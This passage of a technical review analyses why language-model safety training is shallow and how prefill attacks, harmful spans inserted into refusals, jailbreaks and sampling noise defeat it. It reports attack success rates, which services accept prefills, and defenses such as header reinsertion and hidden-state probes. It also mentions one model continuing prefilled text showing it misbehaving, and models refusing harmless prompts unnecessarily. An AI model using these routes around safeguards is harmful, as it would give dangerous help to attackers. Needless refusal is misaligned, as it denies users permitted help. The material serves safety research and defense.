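The next step is to find the gradient of expected harm. A standard identity from reinforcement learning gives it as

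∇E[Harm] = E[ Harm · Σ ∇ log p(y(t) | earlier tokens) ].

Each term ∇ log p, called a score, is the direction in which the weights would have to move to make that token more likely. Young replaces Harm with its starting expectation plus all the changes Δ, and multiplies out. Most of the products average to zero. A change that happened before position t is already fixed when the model picks token t, and the score at t averages zero over the possible tokens. Changes after position t average zero whichever token the model picked. Only the change at position t itself survives, so that position contributes

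E[ Cov( h(t), ∇ log p(y(t) | earlier tokens) ) ].

The covariance is zero unless the choice of token affects the expected harm. If the first k tokens determine the harm score, h(t) stops changing after them and later positions contribute nothing. Young calls the smallest such k the *harm horizon*. If the earlier tokens almost determine the harm score, the size of a later position's contribution is at most proportional to the square root of I(t).

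The chain is small enough to check this by hand. Let p be the probability of a compliant opening and q the probability of harm after it, so that the expected harm is pq. Training adjusts each probability through its log-odds, and the gradients are

- pq(1 − p) ≈ 0.0089 for the opening, and
- pq(1 − q) = 0.0009 for what follows it.

The first few tokens of a response get about ten times as much gradient as later ones. Young concludes that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective, and that neither more data nor better optimization would make it deeper.

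### Do early tokens really settle harm?

A model that samples from all its tokens can hardly have an exact harm horizon, because a response may start with "I cannot" and then give the instructions anyway. Strict invariance can't hold for the same reason. So the useful part of the theorem is the bound for the case where harm is nearly settled.

After a response opens with a refusal, whether it will be harmful seems nearly settled. The experiment with base models supports this, since only 2.1% of Llama's responses were harmful after the best refusal opening. It may not be settled after a harmful opening. When Qi and colleagues supplied Llama-2-7B-Chat with 10 or more tokens of a harmful answer, a little over half of its responses were harmful. A rate near one half leaves the outcome about as uncertain as it can be, unless the model always gives harmful responses to the same requests and never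 to the others.

Whether later tokens affect harm also depends on the judge. Suppose a response gives one step of a recipe and then refuses to continue. If the judge still counts it as harmful, the opening has already determined the harm, and there is nothing left to learn from the later tokens. If the judge counts it as safe, the later tokens do affect harm, and the covariance at those tokens isn't zero. It is therefore inconsistent to assume that the opening determines harm while treating a later refusal as a success that training failed to teach.

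Young's objective can favor deep alignment, which limits the claim that shallow alignment is optimal. If we ignore the network's limits, the objective has a well-known exact solution, in which each response's probability is proportional to its base probability times e^(−λ · Harm). Suppose that after a compliant opening, the base model does harm 90% of the time and refuses 10% of the time, the judge accepts the late refusal as safe, and λ is 5. The harmful branch then has weight 0.9 · e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.006 and the refusing branch has weight 0.1. After that opening, the ideal model would return to a refusal about 94% of the time, however rare the opening was. The reason for shallow alignment in this case must therefore lie in how training proceeds.

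### Training covers only the states that the policy visits

Young's formula averages over prefixes the model itself writes. In the chain, the model reaches the compliant opening once in a hundred responses, so the gradient for what follows is only 0.0009. If every training response started from that opening, the gradient would be 0.09, a hundred times larger. As the model learns to refuse, p shrinks further, and so does the gradient for everything after a compliant opening. If one response in a million opened with compliance, it would take about a million training responses to get a single example.

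Qi and colleagues had already given this explanation in words. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to start with a refusal hardly ever produces a harmful opening that the training could penalize. Supervised fine-tuning has a similar gap because people who write example responses don't naturally write half of a harmful answer and then refuse. In control terms, training tunes the policy only on the states that appear in its data, which in reinforcement learning are the states the policy itself visits. Both methods therefore give the policy little training on the states that follow a harmful opening.

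This also complicates the comparison with the 2024 measurements. Young predicts the average divergence between the trained model and the base model over the trained model's own responses, which are nearly all refusals when the requests are harmful. Qi and colleagues measured the divergence along harmful answers that another model had written. A model could stay close to its base model on one kind of text and differ greatly on the other.

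An experiment by Fu and colleagues fits the idea that the states a model visits in training matter. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on its own responses, with the safety-instructed copy providing a target at every token. Before this training, the model gave harmful answers to 63% of the requests in HarmBench, another standard test set, so its own responses took it through many harmful states. The training cut the success rate of prefilling attacks from 37.3% to zero. But ordinary fine-tuning on refusals the model had written under a safety instruction also cut the rate, to 3.8%, so some of what a model learns from refusals evidently carries over to states that the refusals don't contain.

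One reason for such carry-over is that all positions share the same weights. In a transformer, an update that makes "I cannot" more likely at the first token also changes the predictions at the fiftieth. Young's main result on where training ends up instead assumes that each position has its own parameters. Under that assumption and for small λ, the KL divergence at position t is at most on the order of λ² · I(t), so it vanishes beyond the harm horizon.

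Young shows in an appendix that when weights are shared, the divergence at late positions can be above zero, as in the Llama-3.1 measurement, but is uncorrelated with harm beyond the harm horizon. This is true almost by definition, because nothing can correlate with a harm score that is already fixed. Young also predicts, more strongly, that after a harmful opening the trained model will be hardly more likely than the base model to turn back to a refusal. That doesn't follow from the zero correlation and has to be tested. Young proposes measuring the divergence and the chance of a refusal together at each position.

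### A confident model has little left to learn

Young's theorem applies to responses that the model samples during training. Supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization usually use fixed examples. For these, *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation, based on the model's confidence rather than on harm. After "I cannot fulfill your", a base model already assigns a high probability to "request", so training on that token changes little.

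They call this property *autoregressive consistency*: for any ε above zero, there is a position after which the base model gives each next token of the response a probability above 1 − ε. In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient with respect to the correct token's logit (its score before the softmax) has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. This is 0.9 when p is 0.1, but only 0.01 when p is 0.99. Lyu and colleagues prove more generally that when the model is this confident, the gradient of its predictions with respect to the weights is at most C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the weights affect the logits. They then show by induction that, for both training methods, predictions at late positions stay close to the base model's over many updates.

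The proof requires small updates. The permitted learning rate shrinks as the number of updates grows, which limits how far the weights can move in total. The proof also assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens. The theorem therefore shows that late predictions change little if the weights don't move far, but real training may move them further.

The assumption about confidence is only roughly true. Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assign to each next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. It rose sharply after the first few positions but levelled off at around 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the factor √(2ε) equals 1, so the bound no longer guarantees any reduction. They describe the result as evidence for a "soft" version of the assumption, since there are often several good ways to continue a sentence. An average of 0.5 could also come from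 many tokens with probabilities near 1 and many near 0, and the argument would then still hold for those near 1.

The gradients that Qi and colleagues measured while undoing a chat model's safety training fit this explanation. The model gave the first tokens of the harmful answers a low probability, so those tokens produced large gradients, while later tokens were easier to predict and produced small ones. But this model had already been trained to refuse, and gradients may not follow the same pattern across tokens when a base model first learns to refuse.

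Fu and colleagues seem to disagree, since they describe supervised fine-tuning as spreading its gradients over the whole response. They argue that the training loss gives every token equal weight. But equal weight doesn't imply equal gradients, because a token that the model already predicts well contributes little whatever its weight. Fu and colleagues measured how far the trained model remained from the safety-instructed copy rather than gradients, so the two papers don't report conflicting gradient measurements.

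### Incomplete learning

Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal weakens at later token positions, because early tokens affect all the predictions that follow, while later tokens depend on long contexts that dilute the gradient. Safety training therefore starts to change the model's preferences throughout the response but leaves the change incomplete in the later part.

The argument that a long context weakens the gradient is less exact than the arguments from I(t) and next-token confidence, which give precise reasons for a small gradient. A long context doesn't have to weaken the gradient in a transformer, because the loss at every position passes back through the same number of layers and attention connects a late token directly to the early ones.

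Bach and colleagues counted what they call base-favored tokens, which the base model gives a higher probability than the aligned model does. After harmful requests with adversarial openings, they found about 45 such tokens at the first positions and 35 from position 15 onward. For harmless requests, the counts were 30 and 25. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. The counts are hard to interpret because probabilities add up to one, so any two models with different probabilities must have some base-favored tokens. Bach and colleagues also attribute the high early counts to competition between old and new preferences, and the lower late counts to insufficient training, so their account could explain either a high or a low count.

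Their intervention is more informative. As Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated each token, they lowered the scores of tokens the base model favored more, in proportion to the gap, which exaggerated whatever differences safety training had left between the two models. After a harmful opening of four tokens, this cut the share of successful attacks from 47.5% to 0.2% and barely changed results on general benchmarks. If the differences after the opening had nothing to do with safety, exaggerating them shouldn't restore refusals so reliably. The chat model apparently still leans toward refusal, but too weakly to refuse without the intervention. This counts against Young's stronger prediction, although four tokens is a short opening and the divergence is still fairly high there.

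### Which measurement would separate the explanations?

All three explanations predict that safety training will have less effect on later tokens, so another KL curve that declines with position would support them equally. A more useful experiment would measure the gradient at every position while a model is learning to refuse, in responses where the decision to comply or refuse comes late. For example, the model could first write a hundred tokens of harmless background. The gradient at the decision should be small if position itself weakens the signal, and large if the signal depends on harm or the model's uncertainty.

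The models that write an explicit decision approximate this experiment. Their divergence peaked near the decision rather than at the first token, which is evidence against an effect of position alone. This result doesn't show whether the peak comes from harm or uncertainty, because the word "COMPLY" or "REFUSE" is hard to predict and also determines whether the response is harmful.

Separating those two explanations would require tokens that are hard for the model to predict but don't affect harm, such as a character's name in a story. Under Young's formula, reinforcement learning on a harm score gives these tokens an average gradient of zero, although individual samples will be noisy. The argument from confidence gives no reason for their gradient to be small. Supervised fine-tuning gives them a gradient simply because the model assigned them low probability. Harm may therefore determine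 where reinforcement learning acts, and confidence where supervised fine-tuning acts. Most chat models have been trained with both.

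## Does this view explain why prefilling a response succeeds?

Let x be a prompt containing a harmful request, and let a be an opening that an attacker supplies for the response. Generation normally starts at x, where the hitting probability h(x) is low, but prefilling makes it start at the longer prefix (x, a), where the probability of harm is h(x, a). The proposed explanation is that prefilling succeeds because this longer prefix is outside the system's closed-loop safe set, where the model would rarely end up on its own.

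A low risk at x can coexist with a high risk at (x, a). Since h(x) is an average over all possible openings, weighted by how likely the model is to write them, no single opening can contribute more than the total:

p(a | x) · h(x, a) ≤ h(x).

Suppose h(x) is 0.001. If the model writes a certain opening once in ten responses, the risk after that opening can be at most 0.01. But if the model writes it once in a million responses, the inequality only limits the risk to 1,000, which rules out nothing. So safety tests that start from the prompt provide almost no information about the risk after openings that the model hardly ever writes, and training can improve the test results just by making such openings rarer.

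### What does the safe set add to shallow alignment?

Part of this explanation is circular. The closed-loop safe set is defined by the hitting probability, so any prefill that usually leads to harm is outside it by definition. The substantive claim, that safety training barely changed what the model does after a compliant opening, comes from the work on shallow alignment.

The view does imply that prefilling can measure the risk in a branch with little compute, even if ordinary sampling might take a million responses to reach that branch. This works because a model continues inserted tokens just as it would its own, provided the format is the same.

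Kien Do, a software developer at the security company Trend Micro, mentions research suggesting that some newer models, particularly Claude Opus 4.5, can detect inserted text. This doesn't invalidate the measurement. A model can detect that an opening is unlike anything it would write, but it would respond the same way if it had happened to write that opening itself.

The view also suggests that success should depend on which prefix the attacker creates, not just on how many tokens the attacker skips. If all of a model's safety lay in its first few tokens, any opening that got past them should work about equally well. *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026) found large differences. Across six recent models, the average success rate on harmful requests was 19.6% for a generic agreement to help, 47.1% for an agreement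 that named the requested topic, and 73.7% for the most effective kind of opening. The safe-set view is consistent with these differences but can't predict them without measuring h for each opening.

A more demanding test is to move the model to a different prefix, without changing its weights, and check whether it refuses again. If prefilling works only because of where it starts the model, it should be possible to restore refusal this way.

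### How does success depend on the length of the prefill?

In the 2024 experiments by Qi and colleagues, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave almost no harmful responses to the HEx-PHI requests without a prefill. When the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer were supplied, 42.1% of its responses were harmful, rising to 57.0% with 40 tokens. Most of the increase came from the first 5 tokens. A compliant opening made a harmful response much more likely but didn't guarantee one, even at 40 tokens.

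In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) extended the test to much longer prefills. Strong models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers used OpenAI's service to fine-tune a GPT model to stop refusing. It answered every request in four test sets (AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI), with answers averaging more than 3,500 tokens. The researchers then gave other models the first part of each answer, up to 2,500 tokens, and let them continue. They counted a continuation as a refusal if its first 50 tokens contained a phrase such as "I cannot".

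On AdvBench, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% without a prefill to below 10% with a 25-token prefill, even for recent models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time with a 100-token prefill, and its rate dropped toward 0–15% as prefills grew longer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B that had been further trained to return to a refusal partway through a harmful answer. After 500 tokens, it refused between 47.0% and 61.3% of the time, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version never exceeded 1.3%. They treat this as a failure because a longer attack still defeats the training. But such training typically places the refusal within the first hundred tokens, so refusing about half the time at 500 tokens also suggests that the training generalizes well beyond its examples.

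The scoring method limits what these rates show about harm. A keyword search counts a vague or harmless continuation as a failure if it contains no refusal phrase, and it misses a refusal that begins at token 60. It can also count "I cannot stress this step enough" as a refusal, or a response that refuses and then resumes the instructions. The scoring method may partly explain why a refusal rate below 10% looks so much worse than the 57.0% harm rate for Llama-2, although the models, requests and prefills also differed.

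### Refusal returns when a new turn begins

Chat software marks the start of the model's turn with a few special tokens called the assistant header. Zhang and colleagues found that when they inserted this header again in the middle of a harmful answer, the model usually refused, as if it were starting a new reply.

They turned this into a defense that needs no training. At regular intervals, for example every 100 tokens, the software copies the response, adds the header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the response with it. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original.

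For the ordinary Gemma-2-9B, this raised the refusal rate after 500 harmful tokens from at most 1.3% to between 79.2% and 93.6%. Anthropic's interface didn't allow direct access to the header, so the test on Claude Sonnet 4 approximated it with an extra, nearly empty assistant message. The refusal rate rose to at least 90% on all four test sets, whatever the length of the prefill.

These results show that the prefixes were still viable, provided that the failure set covers only harm the model adds. If it covers any text with a harmful passage, a 500-token harmful prefill is already in the failure set, and no continuation can change that. Judging only what the model adds makes sense here because the attacker already had the prefill. Struppek and colleagues also do this by hiding the prefill from their judges.

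Viability alone is a weak property for text, because the model could always have stopped generating. The header experiment shows the stronger result that, for nearly every request, the same few tokens lead to a prefix from which the model's own sampling usually refuses. So there was a short path back into the closed-loop safe set, but ordinary sampling almost never followed it.

The header might simply restart the conversation. These models refuse nearly all AdvBench requests when asked directly, so they might refuse in a new turn with the request still in view, whatever the text in between contained. Jailbreak prompts are a better test because they get the model to comply at the start of a turn. If the header only restarts the conversation, the model should often comply again.

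Zhang and colleagues tried four jailbreak methods on Gemma-2-9B, with a check every 25 tokens. The attacks' average success rate on AdvBench fell from 76.5% to 19.5%. The harmful text therefore seems to help the model refuse, although repeated checks also give it more chances to do so. The effect was much weaker for Ministral-8B, where the success rate fell from 98.0% to 60.0%.

### What do the hidden states show?

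If the model refuses after the header partly because of the harmful text, its hidden states at the header should contain information about that text. To check this, Zhang and colleagues collected 20,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful conversations. They inserted the header at 25-token intervals through the first 500 tokens of each answer and recorded the hidden state at one of the header's tokens. This gave 600,000 examples for training a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

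On separate validation conversations, the probes identified harmful answers with more than 99.5% accuracy across model families. Guessing "harmless" every time would score about 67%. Probes that used the latest ordinary token, without an inserted header, were much less accurate.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmful and harmless cases also became easier to tell apart at the header as the answers grew longer, while refusal rates fell. If the model had failed to refuse because it no longer represented the harm, the cases should have become harder to tell apart. This is good evidence that the information was available and that the policy didn't use it to refuse.

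An example from Gemma-2 suggests the same thing. Features associated with refusal stayed almost inactive throughout a harmful continuation, then became strongly active at the inserted header. However, this was a single prompt, and the tool used to find the features was trained on the base model rather than the chat model.

The header makes the network run again on the text so far, and the probe measures the result of that computation. The earlier hidden states must have contained the necessary information, but the network may not have combined it into a clear signal until the header was added. The probe's result therefore doesn't show that the model had classified the answer as harmful all along.

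The training data may also contain a confound. The harmful answers came from a jailbroken GPT model and the harmless ones from two other collections, so a probe could score well partly by recognizing the GPT model's style. The prefill tests can't rule this out because a jailbroken GPT model wrote those prefills too. But style can't be the whole explanation, because in the jailbreak tests the model under attack wrote the harmful text itself, and the probe still cut average attack success on Gemma-2-9B to 2.0%.

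### How well does it work as a defense?

The probe can replace the 20-token trial continuation. The software inserts the header into a temporary copy, reads one hidden state and stops the response if the probe detects harm. The table compares the methods on Gemma-2-9B. Granite Guardian is a separate IBM classifier that reads the text. XSTest is a set of harmless prompts that contain alarming words.

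| Method | Refused or flagged after 500 harmful tokens | Average jailbreak success on AdvBench | Refused or flagged on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 0–1.3% | 76.5% | 14.0% |
| Model trained to return to refusal | 47.0–61.3% | 62.5% | 12.8% |
| Header and trial continuation | 79.2–93.6% | 19.5% | 6.2% |
| Header and probe | 99.7–100% | 2.0% | 0.4% |
| Granite Guardian | 95.6–99.6% | 0.5% | 8.6% |

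The comparison in the second column is somewhat unfair because the first two models have to switch to refusing in the middle of an answer, while a classifier only has to recognize that 500 tokens of harmful text are harmful.

The 0.4% figure for XSTest must count only the responses that the probe flagged, because a filter can't undo the model's own refusals. Someone using Gemma with the probe would still see the model itself refuse about 14% of these prompts. On seven ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of responses.

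Granite Guardian stopped slightly more jailbreaks than the probe on four of the five models tested. The probe's main advantages are fewer false alarms and faster checks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that checking a 10,000-token response takes about 25 milliseconds with the probe and nearly 500 with a separate classifier about the size of the model. The probe is fast enough to run repeatedly while the user is reading.

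Further fine-tuning weakened some defenses more than others. Zhang and colleagues trained Gemma on harmless instructions and then tested it with 100-token prefills. The refusal rate of the version trained to return to refusal dropped from 90% to 10% within 50 training steps, while the probe still caught more than 99% of cases after 1,000 steps. The probe was less reliable against jailbreak prompts. The success rate of one method, AutoDAN, rose from 2% before the fine-tuning to 42% after 200 steps.

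None of the four jailbreak methods is designed to fool the probe, so an attacker who targeted it directly might do better. Some harmful text can also reach the reader between checks. Anyone who runs the model on their own computer can switch the checks off, so the defense is useful mainly to companies that control the software.

### How do models from 2026 respond?

Struppek and colleagues tested 50 open-weight models in early 2026 with 179 harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They prepared 23 kinds of opening in five versions each, for 115 attempts per request. They counted an attempt as successful only if two automated judges both rated the response as strongly helpful to someone intending harm.

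If a request counts as broken when at least one attempt succeeds, the share of broken requests approached 100% for nearly all the recent large models. It was still 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most resistant of them. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones from the same family.

This is a practical test of the robust safe set, with the 115 openings as the adversary's list. But over 115 independent attempts, even a 1% chance of harm per attempt would produce at least one harmful response for about 69% of requests. Struppek and colleagues therefore also made 115 attempts per request without any prefill. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful response to 83% of requests in that test, so prefilling had little room to raise the rate. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused much more consistently without a prefill, and the openings made a large difference for them.

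The behavior of reasoning models fits the header experiment. When the attacker supplied the start of the reasoning, several models wrote harmful instructions there and then refused in the final answer. The marker that separates reasoning from answer seems to act much like a new header, returning the model to a position where it was trained to refuse. By then, these models had often already written the harmful instructions, and Struppek and colleagues counted such cases as successful attacks because the attacker can read the reasoning.

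The larger gpt-oss model resisted better. Prefilling its reasoning succeeded on only 25% of requests, because the model usually explained why the request was disallowed and refused. If the attacker skipped the reasoning stage and prefilled the answer, the success rate rose to at least 99%. So this model's safety depended heavily on reasoning before it answered.

Skipping the reasoning also made gpt-oss less capable. Its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 96.2% by 10 to 54 percentage points, depending on the opening. An opening written to match the model's habits reduced accuracy by only 4.8 points and got the model to comply with 92.2% of the harmful requests. The judges didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, so the rates measure compliance more directly than real danger.

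There is less public evidence about closed models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5 as "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5 was also more likely to continue a prefilled text in which it appeared to be misbehaving on its own initiative, which the UK government's AI Security Institute also observed. Anthropic didn't consider this behavior actively dangerous. These results show that newer models don't necessarily resist prefilling better.

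### Which services still allow prefilling?

Anthropic's 2025 documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended prefilling for producing particular formats and keeping Claude in character during role-play. The company removed the feature with Claude 4.6. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, prefilling a current model's response returns an error.

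OpenAI's own interface doesn't allow prefilling either. Kien Do quotes an OpenAI engineer who called prefilling very useful for prompt engineering but said that "it gets around some of our policy/safety training". In the spring of 2026, Do found that Amazon's Bedrock service rejected prefills. Google's Vertex AI accepted them for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for Claude Opus 4.6, and Microsoft's Azure accepted them for GPT-4o. Common programs for running open-weight models, such as Ollama and vLLM, accepted them by default.

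Where a service accepted the prefill, every model failed at least occasionally. In 420 attempts per model to obtain malicious code or hidden system instructions, Do succeeded 15.7% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 8.3% with Claude Sonnet 4, 3.3% with Qwen3-32B and 1.4% with GPT-4o. These are rates per attempt, so they are not directly comparable with the much higher figures of Struppek and colleagues. At 3.3% per attempt, 115 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

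Do also notes that models on Azure may backtrack after accepting the inserted message. This may be because the service closes the message and opens a new turn, which would in effect reinsert the header. If so, the low rate for GPT-4o is partly due to the formatting rather than the model's resistance to a true prefill.

Blocking prefills gives the adversary fewer possible insertions, so more prompts fall inside the robust safe set, but it doesn't change the hitting probability after a compliant opening. A rule that only requires the last message to come from the user also still allows invented replies earlier in the conversation, and Do's most effective attacks combined such replies with prefilling. Developers of open-weight models can't enforce even that rule once people have downloaded the weights, so they have to make the model itself safer after a compliant opening.

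## Does it explain harm that begins after a response has started safely?

A prefilled opening puts the model in a bad state before it has written anything. Harm can also begin several sentences into a refusal if a disturbance, such as inserted text or an unlucky draw during sampling, pushes the response off course.

After the disturbance, the model is in the same position as after a prefill, but the condition for safety is stricter. To withstand prefilling, the model only needs a low hitting probability after each opening an attacker might supply. If the attacker can insert a span once, at any point, every prefix the response is likely to pass through must be in the robust safe set.

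### A short harmful span inside a refusal

Lyu and colleagues tested this by cutting off a refusal at a random token, adding the first few tokens of a harmful answer to the same request, and letting the model continue. If the cut falls at the start, the test is ordinary prefilling. On HEx-PHI requests, the attack success rate was above 75% for both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B, and even ten harmful tokens could redirect a response.

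They also compared two versions of the Llama model, one further trained on ordinary refusals and the other on refusals that followed a 50-token harmful opening. The table gives their attack success rates.

| Harmful tokens supplied | Ordinary refusals: at the start | Ordinary refusals: inside a refusal | Refusals after harmful openings: at the start | Refusals after harmful openings: inside a refusal |
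|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 75.3% | 76.6% | 3.8% | 18.4% |
| 50 | 80.4% | 80.4% | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| 75 | 81.6% | 83.6% | 13.2% | 27.6% |
| 100 | 84.3% | 85.8% | 20.9% | 34.3% |

The version trained on ordinary refusals got no measurable protection from having already begun to refuse. The two columns differ by at most two percentage points, about as much as the results varied between training runs.

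Lyu and colleagues, like Zhang and colleagues, only searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases, which probably overstates the harm. This is a bigger problem here than for prefilling, because the second half of a refusal often explains the dangers or suggests a helpline without repeating "I cannot". Scoring refusals with nothing inserted, or with a harmless span inserted, would show how often this search misses a refusal.

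Insertion offers little advantage over prefilling as an attack, because both require control over part of the model's response and they work about equally well. The insertion test is more useful for studying refusals.

### Is a refusal absorbing, and does depth measure safety?

A state is *absorbing* if the system never leaves it. Refusal is absorbing in both the invented chain and Kao and colleagues' analysis. This is a reasonable approximation when the model writes undisturbed, since even a base model rarely turned harmful after a good refusal opening. It fails once someone else can write into the response.

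In the invented chain, refusal was in the robust safe set only because the adversary had to act at the start. If the adversary can insert the compliant opening at any time, with the same effect, an unfinished refusal has a 0.9 chance of leading to harm, and only responses that have ended remain robustly safe. Ending a refusal promptly therefore gives some protection, although the user can still send another message.

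The test also suggests that making safety "deeper" may not be enough, if depth means the number of harmful opening tokens from which a model can recover. The version trained on harmful openings does well by that measure. Attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time after 25 harmful opening tokens, but 18.4% of the time when the same number of harmful tokens appeared inside a refusal. Lyu and colleagues found similar gaps at 25 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B (1.3% and 18.3%) and Gemma-2-9B (7.1% and 13.2%).

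The comparable rate without training on harmful openings was 76.6%, so much of what the model learned did carry over to insertions it had never seen. Their description of this as poor transfer therefore seems too harsh. Depth is a relevant but incomplete measure of safety.

Lyu and colleagues propose a measure that depends on the state instead of the position. Their *harmful margin* compares a harmful continuation with a refusal from the same prefix:

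Φ(s) = log p(harmful span | s) − log p(refusal span | s).

If the model gives the harmful span a probability of 0.02 and the refusal 0.001, the margin is ln 20, or about 3. Computing the margin takes much less computation than computing the hitting probability because it requires no sampling. But the margin compares only particular wordings, so it would still be about 3 if the model refused half the time with different wording, even though the real risk would then be much lower.

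As with prefilling, the safe-set view is consistent with the insertion test's result but doesn't predict it. Lyu and colleagues again propose autoregressive consistency as the cause, here meaning a model's tendency to continue text in the direction it has already taken.

### Random sampling as a disturbance

Sampling can disturb a response even without an adversary, and temperature controls how much. At temperature T, each probability p becomes proportional to p^(1/T). In the invented chain, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 cuts the odds against a compliant opening from 99:1 to about 10:1, so the opening's probability rises from 1% to 9.1%. The odds of harm after that opening fall from 9:1 to 3:1, which lowers its probability from 90% to 75%. The overall risk still rises, from 0.9% to 6.8%.

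Noise makes the less likely option more likely, so it raises the risk of harm where the model mostly refuses and lowers it where the model mostly complies.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured the effect on four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 876 harmful requests 20 times, at temperatures from 0 to 1, and a judge labeled every response as a refusal, partial help or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18–28% of requests, depending on the model. Yet full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that responses at higher temperatures may have been less coherent. Noise may also have turned some compliant answers into refusals.

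Labels changed for 5–12% of requests even at temperature 0, where a model should give the same response every time. Larsen attributes this to rounding differences in the hardware and inconsistent judging. So even without random sampling, real software may not always generate the same tokens for the same request.

The changes were concentrated in requests where what counts as harm is unclear. For Llama-3.1-8B, 89.3% of the copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses had the same label. None of the self-harm requests were unstable. Copyright requests may start near the boundary of the safe set, though the judge's labels for them may have been as inconsistent as the model's responses.

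Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, sampled responses at temperatures up to 2, excluding the least likely tokens to keep the text coherent. They took the prompts that each of seven models refused at temperature 0 and sampled ten new responses to each. On average, 91.9% of the responses at temperature 2 were still coherent refusals. But for 14.5–38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model, at least one of the ten was a coherent answer that didn't refuse. At temperature 1, the range was 3.2–17.2%. Some of these prompts were harmless ones that the models had refused unnecessarily, so answering them was not always harmful.

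Most random departures from the usual refusal still ended in a refusal. On harmful JailbreakBench requests at temperature 2, 43% of Qwen2.5-7B's responses departed from the temperature-0 wording within four tokens. Yet about 93% of its responses to the prompts it had originally refused were still refusals. The model evidently has many ways to refuse, and sampling noise mostly switches it between them.

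An inserted harmful span differs from random noise because someone has chosen text that the model would hardly ever write at that point. A refusal can therefore withstand a lot of noise and still fail after ten well-chosen tokens. Whether the refusal belongs to the robust safe set depends on whether the set has to cover deliberate insertions or only random noise.

Howard and colleagues stopped responses at 128 tokens, so their results provide little evidence about whether a long refusal eventually becomes harmful. Refusals usually appeared early. Only 31 of the 8,512 refusals at temperature 0 opened as if complying and declined later, and 29 of those declined before providing any of the requested content.

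### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues' method removes sampling randomness from refusals. The model first generates text at temperature 0, and the software checks after each token whether the text could still be the beginning of a known refusal. If the text stops matching, the software discards it and samples a new response from the prompt at the chosen temperature. If the text keeps matching, the user gets the temperature-0 refusal.

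At temperature 2, this raised the share of preserved refusals from 91.9% to 98.3%. The share of prompts with at least one non-refusal in ten samples fell to 1.5–11.9%. Checking added only 2–4% to the typical response time for prompts that the model didn't refuse. Many of the remaining failures began with refusals that the software replaced with random samples because their wording wasn't on the list.

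The method doesn't make the model better at recovering from a disturbance. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that it also can't help if the model already complies at temperature 0. It preserves unnecessary refusals along with useful ones.

### Do adversarial prompts fit the same picture?

An adversarial prompt acts before the model writes anything, so it sets the starting state. Lyu and colleagues describe GCG, an attack that searches for text to add to a request, as giving the first state a large harmful margin. By itself, this description is as circular as saying that a successful prefill is outside the closed-loop safe set.

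The view becomes more useful if we separate the chance of each opening from the risk of harm after it, because a prompt can raise the chance of a compliant opening, the risk after the opening, or both. In the invented chain, a prompt that raises the probability of the compliant opening from 1% to 80% raises the overall risk to 72% without changing the risk after either opening. Training the model to recover after a compliant opening should help against this kind of prompt. It may not help if the prompt makes a harmful request look innocent, because nothing then triggers the recovery. Lyu and colleagues found that training against inserted spans also reduced the success of several prompt-based attacks, which suggests that those attacks rely partly on the model continuing what it has started.

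For plain requests, the starting state seems to largely determine whether the model refuses. Howard and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the response begins. Given one prompt that the model would refuse at temperature 0 and one that it wouldn't, the classifier ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time on all seven models. An account of how responses move between states adds little in such cases, but it matters more when something interferes later in the response.

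### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models need not write a response from the first token to the last. They start with a response of all blanks, predict a token for every blank at each step, and keep only some of the predictions. The state is then a partly filled response rather than a prefix, but the definitions of the hitting probability and the safe sets can stay the same.

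In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) placed a short phrase at various points in a blank 128-token response before generation began. The table shows how often chat models given a compliant phrase, and base models given a refusal, responded harmfully to StrongREJECT requests.

| Position of the phrase | LLaDA chat, compliant phrase | Dream chat, compliant phrase | LLaDA base, refusal | Dream base, refusal |
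|---|---|---|---|---|
| No phrase | 1.3% | 1.9% | 86.3% | 66.5% |
| 1% of the way in | 93.9% | 74.1% | 7.7% | 10.9% |
| 12.5% | 71.9% | 31.6% | 16.6% | 24.6% |
| 25% | 51.1% | 20.5% | 35.1% | 35.8% |
| 50% | 38.3% | 5.1% | 35.5% | 48.6% |
| 75% | 29.7% | 5.1% | 41.9% | 60.4% |

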